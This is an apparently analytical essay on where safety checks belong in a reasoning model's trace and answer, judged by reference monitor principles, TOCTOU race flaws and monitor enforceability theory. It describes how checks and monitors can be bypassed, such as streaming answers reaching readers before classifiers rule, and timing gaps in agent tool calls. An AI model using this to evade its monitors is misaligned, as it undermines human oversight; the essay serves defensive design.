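# Where in a reasoning trace safety checks belong, judged by reference monitor principles

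## The three criteria for a security check, and the places where a model's output can be checked

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. When it receives a harmful request, the harm can be stopped at several points. A refusal may be determined before the model writes anything, during its reasoning, or only when it starts the answer. Separate programs can also stop the harm, with a trace monitor checking the reasoning and an output classifier checking the answer.

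Whoever deploys the model has to decide which of these points to rely on. Computer security has faced a similar decision since the early 1970s, when engineers had to work out how an operating system should check whether a program may access a file. They developed an ideal called the reference monitor and three criteria for judging any attempt to build one. They also documented many failures in which something changed between a sound check and the action it allowed.

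### The reference monitor

The criteria come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share one machine that held classified files. Earlier computers had served one user at a time, so their operators could isolate each job. Time-sharing systems kept several users' programs in main memory at once and relied on the operating system to keep them apart.

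Anderson judged that the commercial systems of the day could keep accidents contained but offered almost no protection against a user who deliberately tried to break in. Such a user already had permission to write and run programs on the machine. The Air Force could avoid the problem by clearing every user of a machine for the most secret file on it, or by running separate machines. Both options were expensive. Anderson estimated in the study's first volume that a real solution might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of operating the computers that handled classified data.

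The panel proposed the reference monitor. It checks every reference a running program makes to data, another program or a device against the references authorized for the user the program runs for. It also checks the kind of reference, so permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it. One can picture the authorizations as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that requests access), a column for each object (a file, program or device), and the permitted operations in the cells. Someone with authority fills in the table beforehand, and the monitor enforces it.

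Anderson distinguished the reference monitor, which is a concept, from the "reference validation mechanism", the combination of hardware and software that does the checking in an actual system. The mechanism has to meet the three criteria.

Anderson thought only the tamper-proof criterion was self-evident. If a program or a person can alter the mechanism, nobody can rely on its decisions or certify the system around it.

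The always-invoked criterion requires the mechanism to run on every reference by every program, including the operating system. In the first volume, Anderson pointed out that any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An exemption therefore doesn't save work, because someone now has to secure and verify the exempt programs, and quite possibly nobody is doing that.

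The third criterion, verifiability, requires the mechanism to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Everything else in the system depends on the mechanism, so nobody can justifiably call the system secure without establishing that the mechanism works in all cases. Anderson treated this criterion as equivalent to being capable of proof, and did not accept attack exercises as a substitute. Hired intruders who get in have found a flaw, but their failure to get in doesn't show that the system is secure.

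Anderson applied the criteria to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a kind of reference check. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which violates the always-invoked criterion. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would answer this objection, but GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration teams had already broken into it several times. The case shows how the criteria can conflict. A designer can always answer the complaint that a check misses part of the system by counting that part as inside the check, but this makes the mechanism bigger and harder to verify.

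David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who built an early mathematical model of military security, counted the reference monitor among the panel's principal results in an introduction reprinted in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*. The Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, allowed most components of a highly rated system to be untrusted because of its reference monitor. Designers of AI agents, models that act through software tools, have now adopted the idea. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that an agent's monitor must sit outside the model. A rule written into the prompt is mixed with the data it is meant to police, and that data can override it. *Tether* (2026) aims for verifiability with a policy engine written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs.

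Anderson assumed that the system knows who each user is, that the hardware works, that other measures protect the disks and the communication lines, and that a table lists what each user may access. A monitor for files can look up a decision that a person made earlier, but no table lists the sentences that a language model may write. A check on text therefore has to judge the text, and it can judge wrongly even if it runs every time and nobody has tampered with it. Agents' actions raise a similar difficulty. According to *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for them, whether an action is authorized often depends on where the agent's information came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intent that it cannot specify in advance.

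### Complete mediation and the remembered check

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), three years after Anderson. One of them, complete mediation, is the same as the always-invoked criterion: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request.

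Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of one check and reusing it, because when someone's authority changes, every remembered result has to be updated.

Two more of the eight principles apply to checks of a model's output. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small so that people can inspect it line by line for security flaws. Normal use doesn't reveal these flaws, because ordinary users seldom attempt improper access. Fail-safe defaults means granting access only when there is a positive reason to. A mechanism that instead grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse tends to err by letting things through, and the error may go unnoticed. Filters that search for harmful text and pass everything else work this way.

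Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, observed that some of the principles had become staples of the field, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

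A remembered check can become invalid if the thing checked changes before the act that relies on it. Engineers call the interval between the check and the act a TOCTOU gap, from "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this flaw in programs that check the state of a resource before using it.

For example, a colleague opens a shared document, and the system correctly determines that she has permission and shows her the text. A minute later the owner realizes that the document contains sensitive figures and withdraws her access, but she still has the document open. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no comfortable solution in this situation, because letting her continue may be unacceptable and cutting her off at once may severely disrupt her work.

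This example involves no attacker, but attackers do look for such gaps, and an appendix to Anderson's study already described timing flaws. The remedies that MITRE lists differ a lot in strength. The strongest is to lock the resource before the check, so that the program uses exactly what it checked. Shortening the interval makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem. Rechecking after the use can reveal that something went wrong, but too late to prevent it. MITRE even lists leaving out the check, because a check can give a false sense of security.

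### How a reasoning model produces an answer

Where gaps like this could open in a language model depends on the order in which the model produces text. Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a step called prefill. During prefill, it stores intermediate results for every prompt token, so that later steps need not recompute them, and generates the first output token (*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, 2026).

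The model then begins decoding, generating one token at a time based on the prompt and everything generated so far. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this process as continuing until the model generates a special end-of-sequence token. *ThinKV* (2025) describes the same two stages for reasoning models. These models generate both the trace and the answer during decoding, one after the other.

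A little notation helps. Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. The model draws the trace from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt, and then draws the answer from one that depends on both:

*r* ~ *p*(*r* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

Because *r* and *a* are sampled randomly, the same prompt can produce different traces and answers. At the end of prefill, the model has processed *x* and produced only the first token of *r*. The rest of *r* and all of *a* do not exist yet.

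Markers in the text separate the trace from the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format with three channels for two models that anyone can download: "analysis" for the reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls, and "final" for the answer that users see. The reasoning can be long. The smaller model averages more than 20,000 tokens of it per problem on a mathematics competition.

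Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, shows the same order in the output developers receive. The thinking block closes before the text block opens. Developers never receive the raw trace, only an empty block or a summary written by a different model. The model can also skip thinking on a simple request, which leaves no trace for a monitor to read.

The last step is delivery. A service can stream the answer in fragments as the model generates them, or send the whole answer at the end. Some output goes to software instead of a person, as when the model calls a tool to run a search or edit a file.

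Tool calls interrupt this sequence. The model pauses at the call until the result arrives, then continues the same response, possibly with more reasoning. In OpenAI's format, the calls can come inside the reasoning. The tool's result is new input and needs its own prefill. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this an "append prefill", because the model reuses what it stored for the earlier text and processes only the new tokens. Prefill therefore ends many times during a long task, and a tool may have changed something in the world well before the model finishes reasoning.

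### Where a check can sit

*SoK* (2025), a survey of safety filters for language models, sorts them into three groups: those that examine the prompt, those that examine the model's internal workings as it runs, and those that examine the response. Reasoning models need a finer division. In order, a check can sit:

1. On the prompt, before the model processes it. A filter here can block the request outright, without any evidence of what the model would have done with it.
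2. At the end of prefill. The model has now processed the whole request and written almost nothing. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations, can be applied at this point.
3. Within the trace, where a trace monitor can read the reasoning as it grows.
4. Between trace and answer, when the reasoning is complete and the answer has not begun.
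5. On the answer as it streams. A streaming check has the beginning of the answer to go on and must do without the end.
6. On the finished answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail as a filter in this position, between the model's output and the user, which accepts or rejects what the model has produced.
7. After delivery. The service can still retract the text, that is, remove it from the reader's view.
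8. At a tool call. This comes last in the list but often not in time, since a call can interrupt the reasoning. The check has the proposed action in front of it before the action has any effect.

A system can check output at several of these places. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an automated research assistant with checks on its planning, research and output. Each check rates the severity of any harmful content. The highest rating ends the process, and lower ratings lead to a revision that passes to the next stage.

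The list excludes the model's own refusal because no separate program carries it out. Researchers locate the refusal decision by sampling the model repeatedly and finding the point after which whether it refuses or complies hardly varies between samples. That point could fall anywhere from the end of prefill to the opening words of the answer.

### What counts as use

Text is used when a reader receives it, and an agent's action is used when it takes effect, such as when a file changes or a message goes out. An action can take effect some time after the agent proposes it, and the design in *Kairos* uses this delay to check the action. The monitor holds proposed changes in a staging area and outgoing requests at the system's boundary, and releases them after validation. If it refuses one, it notifies the agent, which might otherwise continue as though the action had happened.

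A service can hold the finished answer until the check is over, just as a program can lock a file before checking it. The reader has to wait, but receives the same text that the classifier judged. With streaming, the reader can use the answer from the first fragment, so a verdict on the whole answer arrives when the reader already has most of it. Retraction removes the text from the screen, but the reader may have read or copied it by then.

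Checks at the earlier places differ from file checks. A file already exists when the operating system checks it, and the danger is that someone alters or replaces it. At the end of prefill, the model has not yet written an answer, so there is nothing to lock against changes. A check there can judge the request or predict what the model will do, but the model may then write thousands of tokens that did not affect the verdict.

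Any of these checks should be judged by whether a decision made at one place still holds at a later one. A model that would have refused when it began reasoning may comply by the time it answers. Reasoning that a monitor judged harmless may lead to a harmful answer, and a command that passed its check may run on a file that has since changed.

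## The record of security checks defeated by timing

Engineers encountered timing failures before they had a name for them. The early cases come from the time-sharing systems for which Anderson's panel devised the reference monitor. Those systems could run several activities at once, including some that belonged to the user whose requests the system was checking.

### Interrupts and overlapping transfers

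An appendix to Anderson's second volume describes ways of breaking into the systems of 1972, including one that bypassed the limit on login attempts. Many systems gave a user three tries at a password before rejecting the login, which slowed down anyone trying every possible password. In several of these systems, a user could interrupt the computer while it was printing the message for a wrong password. The system then accepted another attempt without counting the failure, so the limit never took effect and nothing showed the operators that someone was guessing. Anderson traced the flaw to the decision to have the system respond to an interrupt immediately instead of waiting until the state of the user's program was clear.

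The appendix credits Major Roger Schell with identifying a different kind, the "asynchronous attack". By then, computers could move data between memory and a storage device while the processor did other work. Some operating systems borrowed part of a user's memory as work space while handling that user's request. A user could therefore have a transfer running in that memory while the system was using it. A transfer out of memory could copy confidential data the system had put there, and clearing the memory afterwards did not help because the user already had the copy. A transfer into memory could overwrite values the system had stored for later use, which in the worst case gave the user control of the machine.

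Anderson treated interrupts mainly as an attack to try when better methods had failed, because their effects were hard to predict.

### The flaw studies of the 1970s

Two projects funded by the US Defense Department's research agency then tried to classify such flaws. RISOS, at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, sorted operating system flaws into seven categories. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) called one of these "asynchronous validation/inadequate serialization" and noted that it was sometimes called the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. The paper traced the flaw to systems that check a value in memory the user can also change, and later fetch the value from that memory again to use it.

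Their main example is a request to read data from a file into memory. The system checks the destination address and correctly finds that it lies within the user's own memory. If the device is busy, the request waits in a queue, and the user can still change the address. If the address points into the operating system by the time the device is free, the incoming data will overwrite the system's own instructions.

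The gap can also be very long. Some systems, including IBM's OS/MVT, periodically saved a running program's state so that it could restart from that point. The saved file recorded the privileges the program should resume with, but the user could edit that file. Abbott and colleagues advised installations to remove the restart facility or, if they needed it, to keep the saved files under the operators' control.

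They put the login interrupt in another category, logic errors, along with systems that acted before they had finished checking. A user might ask for a printout of part of memory, and the system might start printing while it was still looking up whether the user had permission. By the time it found that the user had none, it could already have printed the forbidden areas. The system failed because it acted before the check was complete, not because anything changed between check and use. The same problem arises when someone reads a streamed answer while a classifier is still judging it.

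The other project, Protection Analysis, ran at the University of Southern California. Richard Bisbey and Dennis Hollingworth wrote its final report in 1978. According to the abstract that UC Davis reprints, the project aimed to make finding flaws less dependent on scarce experts. Its members described types of flaw as patterns to look for, and used the pattern for one type to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in Multics, a time-sharing system. They also hoped to automate the search. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a later attempt at the same task, says they sketched algorithms for this that the program-analysis technology of the time could not carry out.

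Jim Carlstedt's *Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (1978), the project's report on timing, treats the gap between check and use as one kind of serialization error, in which operations happen in the wrong order or at the wrong time relative to one another. A companion bibliography by Carlstedt lists an earlier project report, by Bisbey, Gerald Popek and Carlstedt, that dealt only with this gap, where a value changes between two operations that both assume it stays the same.

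Carlstedt distinguished two kinds of rule, a distinction that helps in deciding where to place checks. An ordinary access rule allows an operation *only if* a condition holds, and otherwise refuses it. A serialization rule allows an operation *only when* the condition holds, and makes it wait until then. A system that needs both but has only access rules can decide every request correctly and still let an operation run at the wrong time.

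Carlstedt also explained why people underestimated these errors. The errors seldom occur by accident, because they usually require an unlikely coincidence, such as two processes reaching the same data within a very short time. When one does occur, operators tend to blame unreliable hardware or some obscure bug. But an attacker can cause the coincidence deliberately, and benefits from the error being hard to find. A long run without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system has no such gap.

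### File names that change their meaning

Two decades later the same flaw was common in Unix programs. Some of these programs run with the administrator's full privileges on behalf of ordinary users. Such a program can open any file, so before writing to a file the user has named, it has to check that the user has permission to write to it. It typically asks the operating system to check permission in one step and to open the file in another, giving the file's name both times. The operating system looks up the name separately each time. If someone makes the name refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked.

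*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) splits the flaw into two conditions. The programming condition holds if a program takes two steps and the second relies on something the first established. The environmental condition holds if someone untrusted can undo it between the two steps. An attacker can exploit the gap only if both conditions hold.

For files, they worked out exactly when the environmental condition is met. A file's full name is a path through a series of directories, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, ending at the file *f*. Write *w*(*o*) for the statement that an untrusted user can change what the name *o* refers to during the interval. Then, with ∨ standing for "or":

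*w*(*d*₁/…/*d*ₙ/*f*) = *w*(*d*₁) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*d*ₙ) ∨ *w*(*f*)

One directory that the wrong person can alter is enough to make the whole name unreliable, however well the administrator has protected the others.

A Unix program can also refer to a file by a file descriptor, which it receives when it opens the file. The descriptor leads to the file without a further look-up, so another program cannot redirect it. If the check and the use go through the same descriptor, they always concern the same file.

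Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool to search source code for pairs of steps that might meet the programming condition, and ran it on a version of the mail program sendmail. The tool reported 24 pairs, and they kept five after checking them by hand. Many of the others were false alarms because the program could never carry out both steps in one run, or because the two steps used different files. One of the five could let a user read other people's confidential files or mail. The next release of sendmail fixed it by using the file descriptor instead of the file name.

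Their search also bears on the verifiability criterion. Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can determine about other programs, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable gap of this kind. Even for a single program, the source code is not enough to answer the question, because whether the environmental condition holds depends on the directories of the machine where the program is installed.

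### Monitors that intercept system calls

The privileged Unix programs checked requests that they were about to carry out themselves, whereas a trace monitor or an output classifier checks what another program produces. The closest precedent for this second kind of check is a family of security tools from around 2000.

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The tools intercepted these calls and allowed or blocked each one according to a policy. This approach was attractive because it could confine an untrusted program without changing the program and with few or no changes to the kernel.

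Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes problems that arose in building Janus, a monitor that checks programs' system calls. To decide whether to allow a call, the monitor has to predict what the kernel will do with it. It therefore keeps its own record of some of the kernel's state, and the two can stop matching. Timing causes another problem, because the details of a call, such as the name of the file to open, often sit in the calling program's memory. The monitor reads them there before the kernel does, and another part of the program can change them between the two reads.

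Robert Watson used this gap to bypass three such tools, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). The gap also made logs of program activity unreliable, because a log could show a harmless request when the kernel had carried out a different one. Some tools rewrote requests to make them safe, but a program could alter the rewritten version too. Watson concluded that the check belonged inside the kernel, at the point where it has its own copy of the request and has locked the objects involved.

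These tools were intended as reference monitors, but they checked one reading of the request while the kernel acted on another. On a strict interpretation, this violates the always-invoked criterion, because the access that took place never went through the check. The tools still appeared to meet all three criteria, since the confined program could not alter the monitor, the monitor ran on every call its policy covered, and it was far smaller than the operating system. Detecting such a failure requires comparing what the check examined with what was later used, because counting how often the check runs will not reveal it.

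### The flaw in current software

The flaw still occurs. A 2026 list of vulnerabilities filed under the Common Weakness Enumeration's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* has 1,408 entries, some as recent as July 2026. The true number may be somewhat lower, since the list draws on databases that partly overlap.

One of the July entries concerns Better Auth, a software library that handles logins. It issued codes that were supposed to work only once. To redeem a code, the library looked it up and then deleted it in a separate step, so two requests arriving together could both find the code valid and both receive credentials. The repaired version deletes the code and returns its value in a single operation, so only one request can get it. The same two-step pattern appeared in 20 other places in the library's code.

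Common Weakness Enumeration also lists a flaw in Diffusers, a library for running generative models. By default, the library runs code that comes with a downloaded model only if the user has agreed. It checked for such code by reading the model's configuration file, then downloaded all the files in a separate request. Both requests asked for the newest version, so if the publisher changed the files in between, the library could run code it had not checked. The gap lasted about half a second in a test, but that is little protection for a popular model that people download all day. Users who asked for a fixed version were safe because both requests returned the same content.

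### What the cases share, and how engineers close the gap

Three conditions recur in these cases: the check and the use are separate steps, the thing checked can change between them, and someone who would gain from the change can influence it. Bishop and Dilger call the first the programming condition and the other two together the environmental condition. A check can be defeated this way only when all three hold, so a designer can prevent this by removing any one.

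The surest way to prevent changes between check and use is to make them a single step, as Better Auth now does. Deferring an interrupt until a check has finished works on the same principle. But a check that runs outside the component that acts, as in the system-call tools, usually cannot be combined with the action in one step, which is why Watson wanted to move the check into the kernel.

If the check and the use have to stay separate, the system can check a private copy and then use that same copy. Carlstedt pointed out that the changed-parameter flaw would disappear if callers passed the values themselves instead of their address. Using a fixed version of a downloaded model gives the same protection. A file descriptor guarantees only that the program uses the file it checked. Someone may still change the file's contents, which Bishop and Dilger count as a separate way for the environmental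 condition to hold.

A system can also check again at the moment of use. The UNIVAC operating system that Abbott and colleagues studied let users reserve any file and checked permission only when a program actually accessed it. Its log recorded the reservations, so it did not reliably show who had read which files. A second check catches changes made before it, but it leaves a new, shorter gap unless the check and the use happen in a single step. Passing the second check also does not prove that the conditions were right earlier. Bishop and Dilger considered testing a file name at both the check and the use while the program runs, and concluded that this would detect exploitable gaps but not prevent their exploitation.

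The remaining option is to leave the gap open and keep untrusted people away from it. Operators did this by locking up the saved program states, and Unix administrators do it by putting sensitive files in directories that only trusted users can change. This option often takes the least work, but it fails silently if somebody later loosens the permissions.

### Where the comparison with language models is loose

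Outside influence is the condition that fits language models worst. When a model answers a single prompt without using tools, the prompt is fixed after prefill, and the user cannot edit the trace or the answer. A check at the end of prefill followed by a long answer therefore meets the programming condition in Bishop and Dilger's definition but not the environmental one, so it would not count as an exploitable gap. The model generates the text after the check, partly by chance. An attacker influences that text earlier, through the wording of the prompt, which is available to the check. The comparison is much closer for agents, which take in new material from outside while they work.

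When an operating system confirmed that a user could write to a file, that was true at the time, and the only uncertainty was how long it would stay true. An early check on a model, by contrast, can only predict what the model will do. If the same prompt leads to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next, no single verdict on the prompt can be right both times.

This makes failures harder to diagnose. If a program wrote to the wrong file, an investigator could reconstruct the system's state at the time of the check and see whether the decision was correct. When a model gives a harmful answer after passing an early check, the check may have misclassified the request, or it may have predicted the likely outcome correctly and the model then produced an unlikely one. Investigators can tell which happened only by running the model repeatedly from the same point.

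The remedies also carry over unevenly. A service can store an exact copy of a finished trace and have a monitor approve it, but the model has yet to write the answer. In the file cases, keeping the checked file unchanged was enough because the program then used that same file. A trace and its answer are different texts, so the protection depends on how closely the answer follows from the reasoning. Checking again later avoids this dependence because the monitor then reads the answer itself.

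## What theory says a check can enforce, given when it looks and what it can do

Checking again later helps only if the later check can still act on what it finds. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out which rules a check can enforce, given how much of a program's run is available to it and whether it can only stop the program or can also change its output.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

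Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such mechanisms have information about the steps taken so far and the next step, but not about what the program will do afterwards or might have done instead.

This restricts the rules the monitor can enforce. Because it follows a single run, the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. The monitor therefore cannot enforce a rule against leaking information if detecting the leak requires comparing runs. It must also step in as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if a later step might repair the violation, because the program could end before then. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

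Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, an older technical term unconnected with AI safety. Write *σ* for a run and *P*(*σ*) for the statement that the run obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run *σ* that breaks it:

there is a finite opening part *σ*′ of *σ* such that *P*(*τ*) is false for every run *τ* that begins with *σ*′

Every violation of a safety property, such as "send no messages after reading a file", happens at a definite point, and nothing that follows can undo it. "Everyone who asks for a resource eventually gets it" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, they may still get it.

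In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may do nothing more.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by stopping the program. For example, it cannot enforce a fixed limit on how many seconds anyone may wait, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

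When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can enforce a stricter one. Stopping more runs never breaks a safety property, but the stricter rule blocks runs that the original permits, and in the extreme case it blocks every run.

Schneider's analysis assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot alter the monitor, and that every relevant step reaches it. The last two assumptions are the tamper-proof and always-invoked criteria. A rule about sending messages also works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the system. Recognising every case is much harder with text, since people can word the same harmful instruction in countless ways.

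### Monitors that can hold and release

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as an editor of the program's actions. Their most capable version, the edit automaton, can suppress actions, insert new ones, or hold actions back and release them later. They judged monitors by soundness, which means the output always obeys the rule, and transparency, which means the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

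What an edit automaton can enforce depends on whether it may delay the program's actions. If it must pass on each action of a permitted run before considering the next, and the program may do anything in any order, it can enforce only safety properties, the same as a monitor that can only stop the program. This is because the automaton has to change something if the actions so far break the rule, and it can then no longer pass on a permitted continuation unaltered.

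If delay is acceptable, the edit automaton can enforce any rule on runs that end, provided an algorithm can determine whether a run obeys the rule. The automaton holds actions back until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. If the run never obeys the rule again, the automaton releases only the longest opening part that did. Ligatti and colleagues illustrated this with a market where customers may pay for apples before or after taking them. The automaton holds whichever action comes first and releases both once the other follows.

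*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, holding actions back until the rule is satisfied fails for some reasonable rules. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens a new file before closing the previous one. It does close every file, but after the first one opens, at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it holds. Answers from a language model end, so this problem matters more for agents that run indefinitely.

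While holding an action, the monitor must also respond to the program as though the action had gone ahead. Ligatti and colleagues pointed out that a monitor can't do this with an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Holding an ordinary answer doesn't affect the model's work, because the model doesn't need a response from the reader halfway through. But holding an agent's tool call may mean pausing the agent as well.

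### A statement that needs a warning

Suppose a service lets a model state the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous (S), but only if a warning (W) comes directly afterwards. If O is any other sentence, the answer O S W O obeys the rule and O S O breaks it. An answer that ends at O S, perhaps because the model reached its length limit, also breaks the rule, but adding W would make it acceptable. The rule is therefore not a safety property, because a violation of a safety property can't be undone by what comes later.

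When S is the next sentence, a monitor that can only stop the model must either stop the model before S or let S through and stop the model if anything other than W follows. The table shows what the reader receives in each case, and what the reader would receive from a monitor that can hold text.

| The model writes | Stop before S | Let S through, then stop unless W follows | Hold S until W arrives |
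|---|---|---|---|
| O S W O | O | O S W O | O S W O |
| O S O | O | O S | O |
| O S, and the answer ends | O | O S | O |

A monitor that stops before S blocks an answer the rule permits, while one that lets S through can leave the reader with the dose and no warning. Both enforce safety properties, but neither property is the rule the service wanted. The stricter monitor enforces "never give the dose", and the more lenient one enforces "write nothing but a warning after the dose". The lenient monitor has the same weakness as the one for Schneider's seller, because it can block everything except a warning but cannot make the model write one.

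Holding gives the right result in all three cases, and the reader waits for only one sentence. The wait would be longer if the rule allowed the warning anywhere later in the answer, because the monitor might have to hold everything after S.

An edit automaton can also avoid the wait. It can insert a standard warning immediately after S and delete the model's own warning if one follows. Ligatti and colleagues describe inserting a required action early and suppressing the duplicate in this way. The technique works here only if a standard warning is enough. If the warning must account for the patient's age or other medicines, the monitor would need to be able to write that warning itself.

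They also showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce more when something else already restricts the program. For example, if a tool has added an instruction to close all files wherever the program can exit, the monitor can safely let the program open files. The monitor can't rely on a language model in this way if the model only usually adds the warning.

Many rules about harmful text don't require a check to hold text back. Once a reader has received working instructions for a weapon, later sentences cannot take them back, so a ban on such instructions is a safety property. A streaming check that can only stop the answer could in principle enforce this ban, if it recognised the instructions in time. If the instructions build up over several harmless-looking steps, the check can withhold the last step, but the reader already has the others. A check does need to hold text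 back when later text can make earlier text acceptable, as when an answer quotes a dangerous falsehood to correct it.

### When an exact check exists

The monitor in this example has to recognise S and W. Ligatti and colleagues likewise assumed that an algorithm can determine whether a run obeys the rule. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, examined when this is possible for the output of a language model. They use these definitions:

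- A **generator** is a program that produces an output from a prompt and a random seed. It is **full** if every finite string is a possible output.
- A **policy** is a set *B* of forbidden outputs. All others are permitted.
- A **guard** is a program that receives a prompt and a finished output and always returns a verdict, block or pass.
- A **monitor** receives the actions of a running program one at a time and can stop the program before the next one.
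- A guard or monitor is **sound** if it blocks everything forbidden, **permissive** if it lets through everything permitted, and **exact** if it does both.

A guard that blocks every output is sound, and one that passes every output is permissive. The difficulty is to do both at once.

Theorem 1 states that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm correctly determines for every string whether it is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They can try pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order until one pair produces *w*, which must happen because the generator is full. They then give the guard that prompt and *w*, and its verdict is correct because the guard is exact.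 The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. So a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted output also lets through infinitely many forbidden ones.

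Some policies are easy to decide. A program can check text for a list of banned phrases in a single pass. The same pass can also check whether a given word ever appears without a second given word directly after it. The warning rule therefore has an exact guard if the statement and the warning have fixed wordings.

Policies about truth or effects are harder to enforce. Amer and colleagues show that no guard can correctly separate all true statements of arithmetic from false ones. A guard also cannot determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether running it will ever cause a harmful action. The program might act only if a long computation finishes, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a computation will finish. For the same reason, a guard cannot determine whether a message will cause harm when its recipient is an idealized one who carries out any program exactly, with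 unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues add that this last result is not a theorem about persuasion, since people do not follow instructions that way.

### Checking at the point of action

Theorem 2 is the equivalent result for monitors. Here the policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden however it continues, as with Schneider's safety properties. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. The proof is similar, because an algorithm can decide which sequences a monitor lets a program complete.

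The two theorems look alike but have different consequences for programs. Suppose the policy forbids deleting a certain database. No guard can read an arbitrary program and determine whether it will ever delete the database. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can let the program run and stop it just before the deletion. This prevents every violation without stopping any harmless run, which is why Amer and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions at the system boundary over judging the text used to request them.

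*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checks that accept or reject a program before it runs with monitors that follow it as it runs. An advance check can enforce exactly the decidable policies. Monitors can enforce more because they can wait until a forbidden event is about to happen. However, the violation may come late in the run, when the system has to undo work that the program has already done. The paper also finds that the class of policies Schneider had identified, even with later refinements, is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, because it includes some policies that no monitor can enforce.

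A check at the end of prefill resembles an advance check, since it has to judge everything that might follow. In the model used by Hamlen and colleagues, a program satisfies a policy only if all its possible runs do. Few language models could meet that standard. If every token has a nonzero probability at each step, every prompt has some chance of leading to a harmful answer, and a check that allowed no such chance would have to refuse every request.

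Monitoring at the point of action is exact only if someone lists the harmful actions in advance and the monitor receives every action and can stop it. Amer and colleagues note that some harmful programs use only ordinary operations. Writing a file is an ordinary operation, for example, but the harm may lie in what the program writes.

They also prove that the advantage disappears when the harmful act is delivering a text, because the monitor must then decide whether the policy forbids the text before it reaches its reader, as a guard must. Checking at the last moment therefore makes it much easier to prevent an agent from deleting files. When the check is on a chatbot's answer, waiting gives it more of the text to work with, but makes it no easier to decide whether the policy forbids that text.

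Removing the opportunity for harm is sometimes easier than detecting the harm. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. No monitor can enforce this secrecy, because it would have to know how the program would have behaved if the file had not been there. But a tool can rewrite the program so that the list of files it receives omits the secret one, and then there is no need to determine whether the program would have revealed it.

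### The computing cost of a filter

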